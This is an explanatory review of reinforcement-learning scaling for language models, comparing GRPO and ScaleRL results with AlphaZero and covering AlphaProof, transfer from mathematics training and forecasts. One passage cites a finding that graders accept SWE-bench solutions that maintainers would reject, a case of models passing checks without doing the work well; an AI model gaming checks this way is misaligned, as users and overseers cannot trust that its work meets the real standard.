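Training reinforces a correct solution much more strongly when correct solutions are rare. If all eight solutions are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

AlphaZero's network learns much more from each game than a model trained with GRPO learns from each solution, because the search gives the network a separate target for every move. GRPO gives the model only one score for a whole solution. It therefore reinforces any mistakes in a solution that happens to end correctly, and discourages the good steps in a failed one. These errors average out only over many attempts. The group's average score partly serves as a value estimate like AlphaZero's, because it measures how well the model usually does on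 the same problem.

Generating eight solutions of 5,000 tokens each takes 40,000 runs of the network. Searching before every token, with the 1,600 simulations AlphaGo Zero used per move, would take 8 million runs for a single solution of that length.

### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested how well the early part of an RL run predicts the rest. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.2 million at $3 an hour. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Each update normally used 48 problems with 16 solutions each. Every 100 updates, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that the team had kept out of training. The share of correct attempts, or pass rate R, followed this law:

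R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The team left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of most runs, when progress was less regular.

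The team combined the best methods it found into a recipe called ScaleRL. In the standard version, A was 0.610, B was 1.92 and Cmid was 2,542 GPU-hours. With these values, the formula puts the model at 90 percent of its total gain after 8,000 GPU-hours and 97 percent after 16,000.

In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained for another 50,000. The new results closely followed the prediction. Fits to different parts of the run gave ceilings between 0.645 and 0.655. A power law fitted to the same early results predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, but the actual scores levelled off near 0.65.

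This was a fairly easy test, however. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93 percent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and the second half of the run would bring it to 98 percent. That would raise the pass rate by at most three percentage points, while the fitted ceiling can vary by two points between identical runs. The result is good evidence that the ceiling was real, but weaker evidence that early training can predict large improvements.

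In the video games StarPilot and Craftax, predictions from small experiments were fairly accurate at 100 times the compute. On reasoning tasks, Khatri and colleagues mostly tested predictions at twice the compute, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports reliable predictions up to about twice the compute in mathematics, with more variation in coding and planning. These reasoning experiments do not show whether RL is as predictable over a hundredfold range as it is on the games.

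The performance ceiling is also lower than in board games. Strength in Hex levelled off at perfect play, whereas the standard ScaleRL model would fail 39 percent of the time even with unlimited training. An Elo-like scale would not remove this limit, because a pass rate of 0.61 means odds of only about 1.6 to one.

### What raises the ceiling?

The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training method. Khatri and colleagues fitted the law to several variations of ScaleRL:

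| Training setup | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Half of the gain at (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion weights | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer solutions | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had the highest ceiling and passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. Longer solutions and larger batches also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. After 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard setup had made 93 percent of its gain, while the setup with longer solutions had made 44 percent of its own. A developer who compared them at that point would have picked the standard setup, which had the lower ceiling.

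Some seemingly minor details had large effects. The team used some GPUs to generate solutions and others to update the weights, and the two sets of GPUs calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function (the formula that turns advantages into weight changes) also raised it substantially.

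Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included how to average over solutions of different lengths, how to scale the advantages, and whether to drop problems that the model had already mastered. But whether a choice affects the speed or the ceiling depends on the rest of the method. When the team removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe, every version had nearly the same ceiling, even without the precise arithmetic or the new loss function. Both changes had helped a weaker recipe more.

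The law also holds only if training remains stable. When the team tested a GRPO recipe like DeepSeek's, performance broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more solutions reached the length limit unfinished. A curve fitted to earlier results would not have predicted the breakdown.

### How much more do large models learn?

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied model size more systematically. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights and measured the error rate L, the share of unfamiliar mathematics problems that a model got wrong. For a model with N weights and training compute C,

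log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Here k measures how efficiently the model learns, and E(N) is a constant for each size. As the model grows, k approaches the limit Kmax, and it is half of Kmax when N equals N0. For models without earlier training in following instructions, Kmax was 0.152 and N0 was 17.4 billion. Those values imply the following:

| Weights (billions) | k | Fall in error rate from ten times the compute |
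|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 1% |
| 7 | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32 | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72 | 0.122 | 25% |
| Unlimited | 0.152 | 30% |

Tan and colleagues fitted the formula without the 72-billion-weight model, and it predicted that model's learning efficiency well. A larger model can be the worse choice for a small compute budget, because each update takes more computation. With equal compute, the 32-billion-weight model was ahead of the 72-billion-weight one early in training.

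The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, but with a Kmax of only 0.07 to 0.09. A developer could therefore expect a new family of models to follow a similar curve, but would need new experiments to find its slope.

This law has no ceiling, unlike the S-shaped one. The two can both fit the same results because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight. Tan and colleagues found that an S-shaped formula also fitted their own results well. The formulas' predictions differ most for much longer training runs, where a developer would most need to know which one is right.

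### More problems or more attempts?

An RL budget can go to more problems, more attempts at each problem or more updates. In 2026, Cheng, Xie and colleagues, in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured compute by the total number of attempts:

C = problems per update × attempts per problem × updates

One study used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of dividing a compute budget. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget up to a limit. On problems that the model initially solved 30 to 60 percent of the time, the limit was about 512, and even 2,048 attempts brought no further benefit. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the limit was 256, because longer training on so few problems made the model worse on new ones.

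On easy problems, extra attempts mostly made the model more reliable, so it more often got four out of four attempts right. On hard problems, they helped it find solutions it had rarely or never found before. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, the probability of at least one success is 8 percent in 8 attempts (1 − 0.99^8), 47 percent in 64, and 99 percent in 512.

The best number of attempts per problem was lower for the hard set than for the easy one. The model never solved many of the hard problems, however often it tried, so much of the compute used for extra attempts was wasted. Updating the model more often on problems it could sometimes solve worked better.

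An update that helps the model solve one problem may make it worse at another. Using more attempts per problem reduced this interference and spread the improvement more evenly. Training only on very hard problems made the model lose its ability to solve easier ones, but mixing in easier problems largely prevented this.

Checking answers can also take a substantial share of the compute budget. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared rewards from simple rules with rewards from a second model that judged each step of a solution. Training reward was highest when about 72 percent of the compute went to updates with rule-based rewards, but only about 44 percent with the second model, since judging also used compute. The best split changed again when they measured final-answer accuracy instead of training reward.

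Their results are too noisy to show which reward is best. The highest accuracy for each type of reward was between 69.8 and 71.4 percent on 500 questions, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Rules for allocating compute in RL depend much more on the model, the problems and the goal than the pretraining rule of about 20 tokens per weight does.

### How much information is in a pass or fail?

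In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord argues that RL gives a language model extremely little information relative to the computation it uses. In pretraining, the model learns the correct next token at every step. At the start, it can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits once the model can predict much of the text.

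In RL, the model writes a whole solution before it receives a pass or a fail. If its chance of success is p, the average information in the result is

information = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, this is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit, the maximum. At p = 0.01, it is 0.066 + 0.014 = 0.08 bits, because a success provides 6.6 bits but happens only about once in 100 attempts, and each failure provides 0.014 bits.

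Ord considers attempts of 10,000 tokens, typical of the first reasoning models, and of a million tokens, his guess for tasks that take a person an hour or two. Dividing the information by the number of tokens gives these upper limits:

| Training signal | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 16 |
| Later pretraining | 3 |
| RL, 10,000 tokens, 50% success | 0.0001 |
| RL, 10,000 tokens, 1% success | 0.000008 |
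| RL, a million tokens, 50% success | 0.000001 |
| RL, a million tokens, 1% success | 0.00000008 |

When RL attempts are a million tokens long and have an even chance of success, later pretraining provides about 3 million times as much information per token as RL. Khatri and colleagues' longest RL run made 7,400 updates with 2,048 solutions each, so its rewards contained at most about 15 million bits, or 2 megabytes. By comparison, the model's 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

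Ord concedes that these figures are limits on the information available, and that a model may learn less from either method. Partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few bits. He also accepts that some information is more valuable, since whether a solution worked is always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly matters.

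### Why so few bits can be enough

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) bases its reply on this last concession. Most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to solving a particular problem, so the useful part can get lost. RL provides very few bits, but they all concern success at the task. The author points out that training a model to imitate its own successful solutions works less well than RL, even though it gives the model a signal for every token, and says RL can bring strong gains within ten updates. The author calls the explanation speculative and provides no new measurements.

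The essay agrees with Ord that RL cannot give a model much new knowledge. A pretrained model may need only a small adjustment to solve a problem reliably, but it could not learn a language from pass-or-fail rewards. Programs that started from random weights had to learn Atari games entirely from play, which helps explain why they needed so much of it.

Experiments on the size of the adjustment support this view. On standard mathematics tests, training a small set of added weights equal to roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the model's total can match training all the weights. Larger models need even smaller updates to get most of the benefit. RL can also work with few different problems. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and found no significant drop in performance when the model was trained on each problem 25 times instead of once. That is far more than the four or so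 passes useful in pretraining. At 100 repetitions, the model began to overfit.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that a method with feedback on every token can match RL's results on reasoning with 10 to 100 times less compute. Richer feedback therefore does help, but by far less than the factor of thousands or millions that Ord's comparison gets from counting bits.

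Ord explains RL's success by saying that it teaches narrow skills in depth but adds little breadth. Tan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Training on mathematics improved performance on other kinds of mathematics problems, but helped only slightly with programming and science and made some of the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

### Paying for longer reasoning

RL helps partly by teaching models to reason at greater length, which costs money every time someone runs them. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published results to compare RL compute with inference compute. He estimates that 10,000 times as much RL compute gives the same gain as 100 times as much inference compute. On one mathematics contest, either increase raises the score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. At that rate, ten times the RL compute gives the same gain as only about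 three times the inference compute, whereas in Jones's Hex experiments ten times the training compute gave the same gain as 15 times the search compute.

Ord (2025) also divided the gains of reasoning models on three benchmarks into the improvement with the same amount of reasoning and the further improvement from reasoning for longer. Longer reasoning accounted for 82, 63 and 92 percent of the total. RL contributed more than the remainder, because it enabled the models to benefit from the extra length.

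Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly. Both sides may be right, since the newest abilities can require expensive reasoning at first and become cheap later. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord says he considers every kind of compute scaling inefficient, because steady gains require inputs to grow exponentially, which cannot continue forever.

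Extra reasoning also helps less when a model has little room to improve. GPT-6 Astra gained a great deal from higher effort on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup. It gained very little when the software preserved its earlier reasoning, because its score in that setup was already close to the maximum.

A model can instead use inference compute to make several separate attempts. If it solves a problem 10 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. This helps most if a program can recognize the correct answer, because otherwise somebody still has to choose among the 20 solutions.

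More reasoning can reduce accuracy. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, cite several studies in which performance on mathematics and logic problems fell once the reasoning became too long. In their own experiments, published in September, they measured how accuracy changes with problem length by giving five models simple tasks, such as adding a list of numbers or checking whether brackets match, with up to 500 items per problem.

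Accuracy fell roughly exponentially as the number of items grew. For addition, the fitted scale of the decline was 26 numbers for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 364 for one with 70 billion. If accuracy starts near 100 percent and falls toward zero, the smaller model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2 percent of the time, and the larger one 76 percent. A constant chance of a mistake at each number, about 3.7 percent for the smaller model and 0.3 percent for the larger, would produce this pattern. Doubling the model's size multiplied the scale by about 1.6.

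The length of the models' solutions also grew as a power law of problem length. Larger models were more accurate but did not use noticeably fewer tokens. All five models belong to the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family from early 2025, which DeepSeek trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

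## Does success at Go extend to superhuman performance elsewhere?

Success at Go could extend to other tasks in two ways. Training on Go might make a network better at other tasks, which is called transfer. Or developers might get superhuman results in another field by training a new network with the same method, even if the Go network is useless for anything else. DeepMind's early work supports reusing the method but not transfer. AlphaZero's algorithm mastered three board games, with a separate network for each. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord recalls that DeepMind hoped its Atari program could use what it learned in one game to help with others, but found that training on one game usually impeded learning another. DeepMind also had a program that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child.

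### What Go provides

Four features make Go easy to practise: exact rules, cheap games (about one cent each for KataGo), a clear winner, and a self-play opponent of about the learner's own strength. Other fields have some of these features:

| Field | Exact rules | Cheap practice | Clear result | Tasks of the right difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from self-play |
| Mathematics | Yes, with a proof checker | Yes | Yes, for a stated theorem | Only if someone supplies problems |
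| Programming | Yes | Mostly | Partly, from tests | Only if someone supplies tasks |
| Driving | For the car, but not for other people | In imperfect simulators | For crashes, less so for good driving | Partly, from chosen traffic scenes |
| Robotics | Approximately | In imperfect simulators | For simple tasks | Only if someone designs tasks |
| Business decisions | No | No | Late and mixed with luck | No |

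Mathematics comes closest to Go. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, enforces the rules and gives a clear result with very little computation. Programming is similar because a computer can run and test code, but tests measure only part of what makes software good. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming test.

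In driving and robotics, a simulator can only approximate a wet road or a pedestrian who hesitates. A program may learn habits that work only because of the simulator's errors, and practice with real machines is slow and risky. Business decisions are even less like Go, partly because their results can take months to appear. If KataGo had waited three months for the result of each of its 4.2 million games, playing them one after another would have taken about a million years.

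### A proof checker as referee

Programs in AlphaZero's family have found more efficient algorithms for sorting and matrix multiplication, two tasks that a computer can score exactly. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a program Google DeepMind built in 2024 that applied AlphaZero's method to mathematical proof.

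AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game played in a proof checker called Lean. Lean displays the known facts and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes these facts or goals. For example, if the goal is to prove that two statements are both true, one tactic splits it into a separate goal for each statement. Lean rejects invalid tactics, and the game ends when no goals remain or the program reaches its computing limit.

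Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. After a split, only the longest branch counts. If a split leaves two goals that need three and five more tactics, the score is −(1 + 5) = −6. If the goals need four tactics each, the score is −5, although both proofs contain nine tactics. This rule encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof's network has two outputs, as AlphaZero's does. One suggests tactics, and the other estimates how far the proof is from complete. A tree search then explores the suggestions. Because a tactic can be almost any short text, AlphaProof can't consider every option as a Go program can, so it samples some tactics and tries more of them along promising lines. When a goal is split into parts, the search also has to prove every part, whereas a Go program needs only one good move per turn.

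Before AlphaProof learned from its own attempts at proofs, its 3-billion-weight network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learned to imitate 300,000 steps from human proofs. Self-play could not supply new problems, so the team had a language model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Even a wrong translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

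The main RL phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, or $5.8 million at $3 per chip-hour. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof could continue training after it received the problem. A language model wrote simpler, more general or otherwise related versions, and AlphaProof practised on them for days. The table shows the share of problems it solved, leaving out Olympiad geometry:

| Compute per problem | Cost at $3 per chip-hour | High-school contests | International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Undergraduate Putnam contest |
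|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | $0.10 | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | $36 | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, extra training | $3,600 | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, extra training | $36,000 | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof's results also varied by subject. With extra training, it solved 76 percent of the past IMO problems in number theory and 73 percent in algebra, but only 20 percent in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements.

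At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each solution, while contestants have hours. Experts also had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaZero's method therefore worked in a new field, but it needed much more human help than in Go and did not reach superhuman performance.

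### The mathematics of 2026

AI progressed from school contests to famous open problems in little more than a year. In mid-2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the IMO, matching the world's best high-school students (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). In February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems. According to its *First Proof submissions* (2026), at least five of the proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had also expected another to be correct, but changed its mind after comments from outside mathematicians. Without a formal proof checker, even OpenAI had trouble telling which of its proofs were correct.

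By August, an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens used to find them would have cost about $2,000 in total at the price of the company's Sol model. People prepared the manuscripts with Astra's help, and Astra then wrote each argument as a proof in Lean.

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts covering 372 of the about 4,000 math problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. It therefore fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it attempted. OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof for 42 percent of the 372. Within four days, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and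 colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs, so the results were not mainly lucky finds from a search for exceptions. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in compute, far less than AlphaProof's most expensive setting.

AI is now superhuman at mathematics, measured by solutions to stated problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In December, djbinder wrote that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that nothing like it had happened before in science.

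These results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the method behind AlphaZero. The general approach, pretraining followed by RL, is public. For the October results, however, OpenAI released prompts for only ten of the proofs, and summaries of the model's attempts at those problems. Neither shows how much RL the model received, which problems it practised on, or whether Lean supplied the rewards, so outsiders can't separate the effects of RL from those of pretraining and long reasoning.

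OpenAI's model clearly drew on human knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes an unusual technique he invented, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. The model used it in solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart", and he had not expected these uses. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, became superhuman at Go without training on any human games.

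Mathematics also differs from Go in what counts as success. Winning is the whole aim in Go, but a theorem can be true and useless. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some of the new ideas to prove useful once mathematicians understand them. People also chose the 4,000 problems, and a proof checker can't reward a model for asking a good question. Hubert and colleagues said that moving from competitions to research would require building new theories, and they left a sense of which mathematics is interesting as an open question.

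### What practice at mathematics does to other skills

If training on mathematics made a model better at everything, developers would not need a good simulator for every field. In October 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. The team applied GRPO to two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion weights and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion. Each trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, for 200 updates with 8,192 solutions each. The team then tested the models on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. The table shows nine of the results, in percent:

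| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Contest programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
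| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Refusing the right requests (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight tests and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. The two models trained on the same problems, yet their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests, so a developer could not have predicted the side effects from the training data alone. Some of the largest changes may have little to do with reasoning. Qwen's initial score on questions about a passage was so low, at 11.8 percent, that the model may mostly have learned to give its answers in the expected form.

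Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its scores to 30.2 percent on contest programming and 46.2 percent on the mathematics contest. But its score on tool use fell further, to 20.6 percent, and on instruction following to 56.7 percent.

Imitation harmed the models' abilities outside mathematics more than RL did. The team also trained both models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Qwen's score on the mathematics contest rose to 63.0 percent, much higher than with RL, but its instruction-following score fell from 66.2 to 22.0 percent. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics.

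The team explains these mixed effects with a simplified model of reasoning, in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that worked on training problems more likely, including on new problems that resemble them. After long training under idealized conditions, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem is

P(works, after RL) = P(favored and works, before RL) / P(favored, before RL)

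where "favored" strategies are those with the most support from similar training problems. Suppose that a model starts with algebra 50 percent of the time, division into cases 30 percent, and exhaustive search 20 percent, and that training favors algebra and cases. On a problem that only algebra solves, its chance of a good start rises from 50 to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. If either cases or search would work, the chance falls from 50 to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent. If only search works, it falls from 20 percent to zero.

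The models' written solutions gave some support to this account. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before RL and 2.66 afterwards. However, 12.7 percent of its solutions after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in any of 16 attempts at the same question before RL. This does not prove that RL created new strategies, because a strategy that the original model used 2 percent of the time has a 72 percent chance (0.98^16) of not appearing in 16 attempts.

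### Can RL widen the range of problems a model solves?

RL can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent. After RL, it solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen from 15.5 to 45 percent, but the original model would almost certainly solve both problems if given 1,024 attempts at each.

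The Berkeley team tested for this by giving each model 1,024 attempts at every problem. The table shows the share of problems that the models solved before and after RL on mathematics:

| Model and test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 1,024 attempts, before | 1,024 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
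| Qwen, BoxNet (a reasoning puzzle) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Range usually shrank on mathematics tests and grew on BoxNet, where the original models rarely succeeded. The mathematics changes are small. Qwen's fall on AIME 2024 and rise on AIME 2025 each amount to two problems out of 30. The BoxNet gains are much larger, and they show that RL can help a model find solutions that the original model missed in a thousand attempts.

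Training in a field can even reduce the number of problems in that field that a model can solve over many attempts. When Qwen's training included programming problems, its success rate on contest programming rose from 19.7 to 31.6 percent with one attempt but fell from 63.1 to 60.5 percent with 1,024 attempts, a loss of about ten problems out of 377. In mathematical research, one correct proof is enough if a checker can recognize it, so a developer might prefer the model that solves more problems over many attempts, even if its average attempt is worse.

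### From tic-tac-toe to algebra

Self-play in games would be an especially easy source of practice if it improved reasoning in general. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three simple games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a tiny form of poker), and a negotiation game. The models reasoned in writing before each move, and training rewarded them only for the game's result. Training used about 51,000 games, fewer than the Go player in the earlier example plays in a lifetime. The team then gave the models eight tests, mostly in mathematics, unrelated to the games.

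| Model | Average before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker, 8 billion weights | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1, trained to follow instructions | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, trained to reason | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The training contained no mathematics problems, so the gains in mathematics transferred from the games. A model improved more by playing against a copy of itself than by playing against a fixed opponent, which it learned to exploit. Liu and colleagues found that the models carried over habits such as dividing a problem into cases, which appeared in 72 percent of game records and 71 percent of mathematics solutions late in training.

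The games probably did more to bring out abilities from pretraining than to teach new ones. The three models that improved most had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Kuhn Poker alone raised the smaller Qwen model to 43.4 percent, nearly as high as all three games together did, although the game is far too simple to teach much mathematics. The model that had already learned to reason gained only 1.4 points. Self-play on simple games may therefore be a useful way to begin training a reasoning model, but these results give little reason to expect it to make an already strong model superhuman.

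### Ord's forecast

In October 2025, Ord hypothesized from his argument about information that RL would give models depth without breadth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose individually, so earlier language models often had abilities that surprised their developers. Ord expected fewer such surprises as companies moved from pretraining to RL, and expected high scores on targeted tests to be a weaker sign of other abilities.

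The experiments support him on what RL does by itself. In the Berkeley study, training on mathematics reliably produced large gains only on tasks close to mathematics, and even there Gemma's score on one of the four mathematics tests fell slightly. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the prediction of depth, but they also show that a single skill can be very broad, since OpenAI's October proofs covered most large areas of mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reconcile with a lack of breadth, unless the model had practised on many similar games.

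Companies can also add breadth one skill at a time. Reed cites Mechanize, a firm that builds RL tasks for AI developers, where an engineer may spend a week building tasks to correct a single weakness in a model. At that rate, correcting a thousand weaknesses would take one engineer about 20 years, which a large company could easily pay for. The finished model would then be broad even if training on each skill did little to improve others, but it would still have gaps wherever nobody had noticed a weakness or found a way to score the work.

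### Practice that nobody can simulate

David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on Go, is trying to use RL to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at his company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and that three of its new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Investors are confident, but their funding doesn't show that the plan will work. The best evidence for the plan outside board games is AlphaStar and AlphaProof, which Silver also worked on, though both began by imitating people.

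Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, also wants AI to learn from its own experience but doubts that simulators can provide enough of it. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake" and describe their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any learner or simulator that a learner's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant correction.

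AlphaProof is a clear exception. Its 80 million machine-translated problems were synthetic data, and they worked because Lean applies the same rules in training as in a real proof. In driving, robotics and business, the simulator differs from the world, so Sutton and Javed's objection is much stronger. KataGo's losses to amateurs' tactics are another reason for caution, because a program with a perfect simulator can still fail in situations it rarely meets in training.

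Reed applies a similar argument to most skilled work. People get good at things through practice, and for most jobs AI companies have only descriptions of the work, not records of someone doing it. Training on such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency would not help if the relevant data do not exist. Reed also thinks AI companies could not build a perfect simulator from inside a data center, because nobody knows what customers will want until they choose. AI would therefore reach superhuman skill in these fields only after companies put it to work in them and collected the results.

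Epoch AI's experiments with *Earthborne Rangers* support part of this argument. Written advice helped the models only a little in July, but by October some of them were improving substantially with practice. If models can learn a job that quickly, companies may need to give them much less real-world practice than Reed expects, at least where feedback is fast and clear.

Business decisions rarely provide such feedback. Suppose a better strategy raises a new product's chance of success from 50 to 60 percent. It would take about 200 launches to detect the improvement with reasonable confidence. KataGo could play 200 games for $2, but a company that launched one product a month would need more than 16 years. A model that advised 200 companies could collect the same evidence from one launch at each, if the companies agreed to share their results.

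## What can a forecaster infer from games?

Games provided good evidence that simple methods improve steadily with more computation, a pattern that also held far outside games. They were less useful for predicting the order in which AI would gain abilities. In 2016, AI researchers expected a program to master Go from about as many games as a human plays decades before AI could do research mathematics, but AI did research mathematics first.

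### Go from fifty thousand games

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in mid-2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. One of their 32 milestones was a program beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They told respondents that Lee had probably played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo a hundred million, or 2,000 times as many. The 42 people who were asked this question gave an even chance of success within 17.6 years, by about the start of 2034.

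Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the question in 2022 and 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The 2023 respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by 2033. Go was among the 33, and they expected only one of the others, fixing a security flaw in a popular open-source project, to take longer. Their expected wait for Go was about a year and a half shorter than in 2022, but the difference could be due to chance. All three rounds therefore point to the early 2030s for Go.

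The milestone still appears to be unmet. KataGo, which used the fewest games of the well-documented Go programs, trained on 4.2 million, or 84 times the limit. But in the two later surveys, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Labs have had little reason to try, since a practice game costs about a cent.

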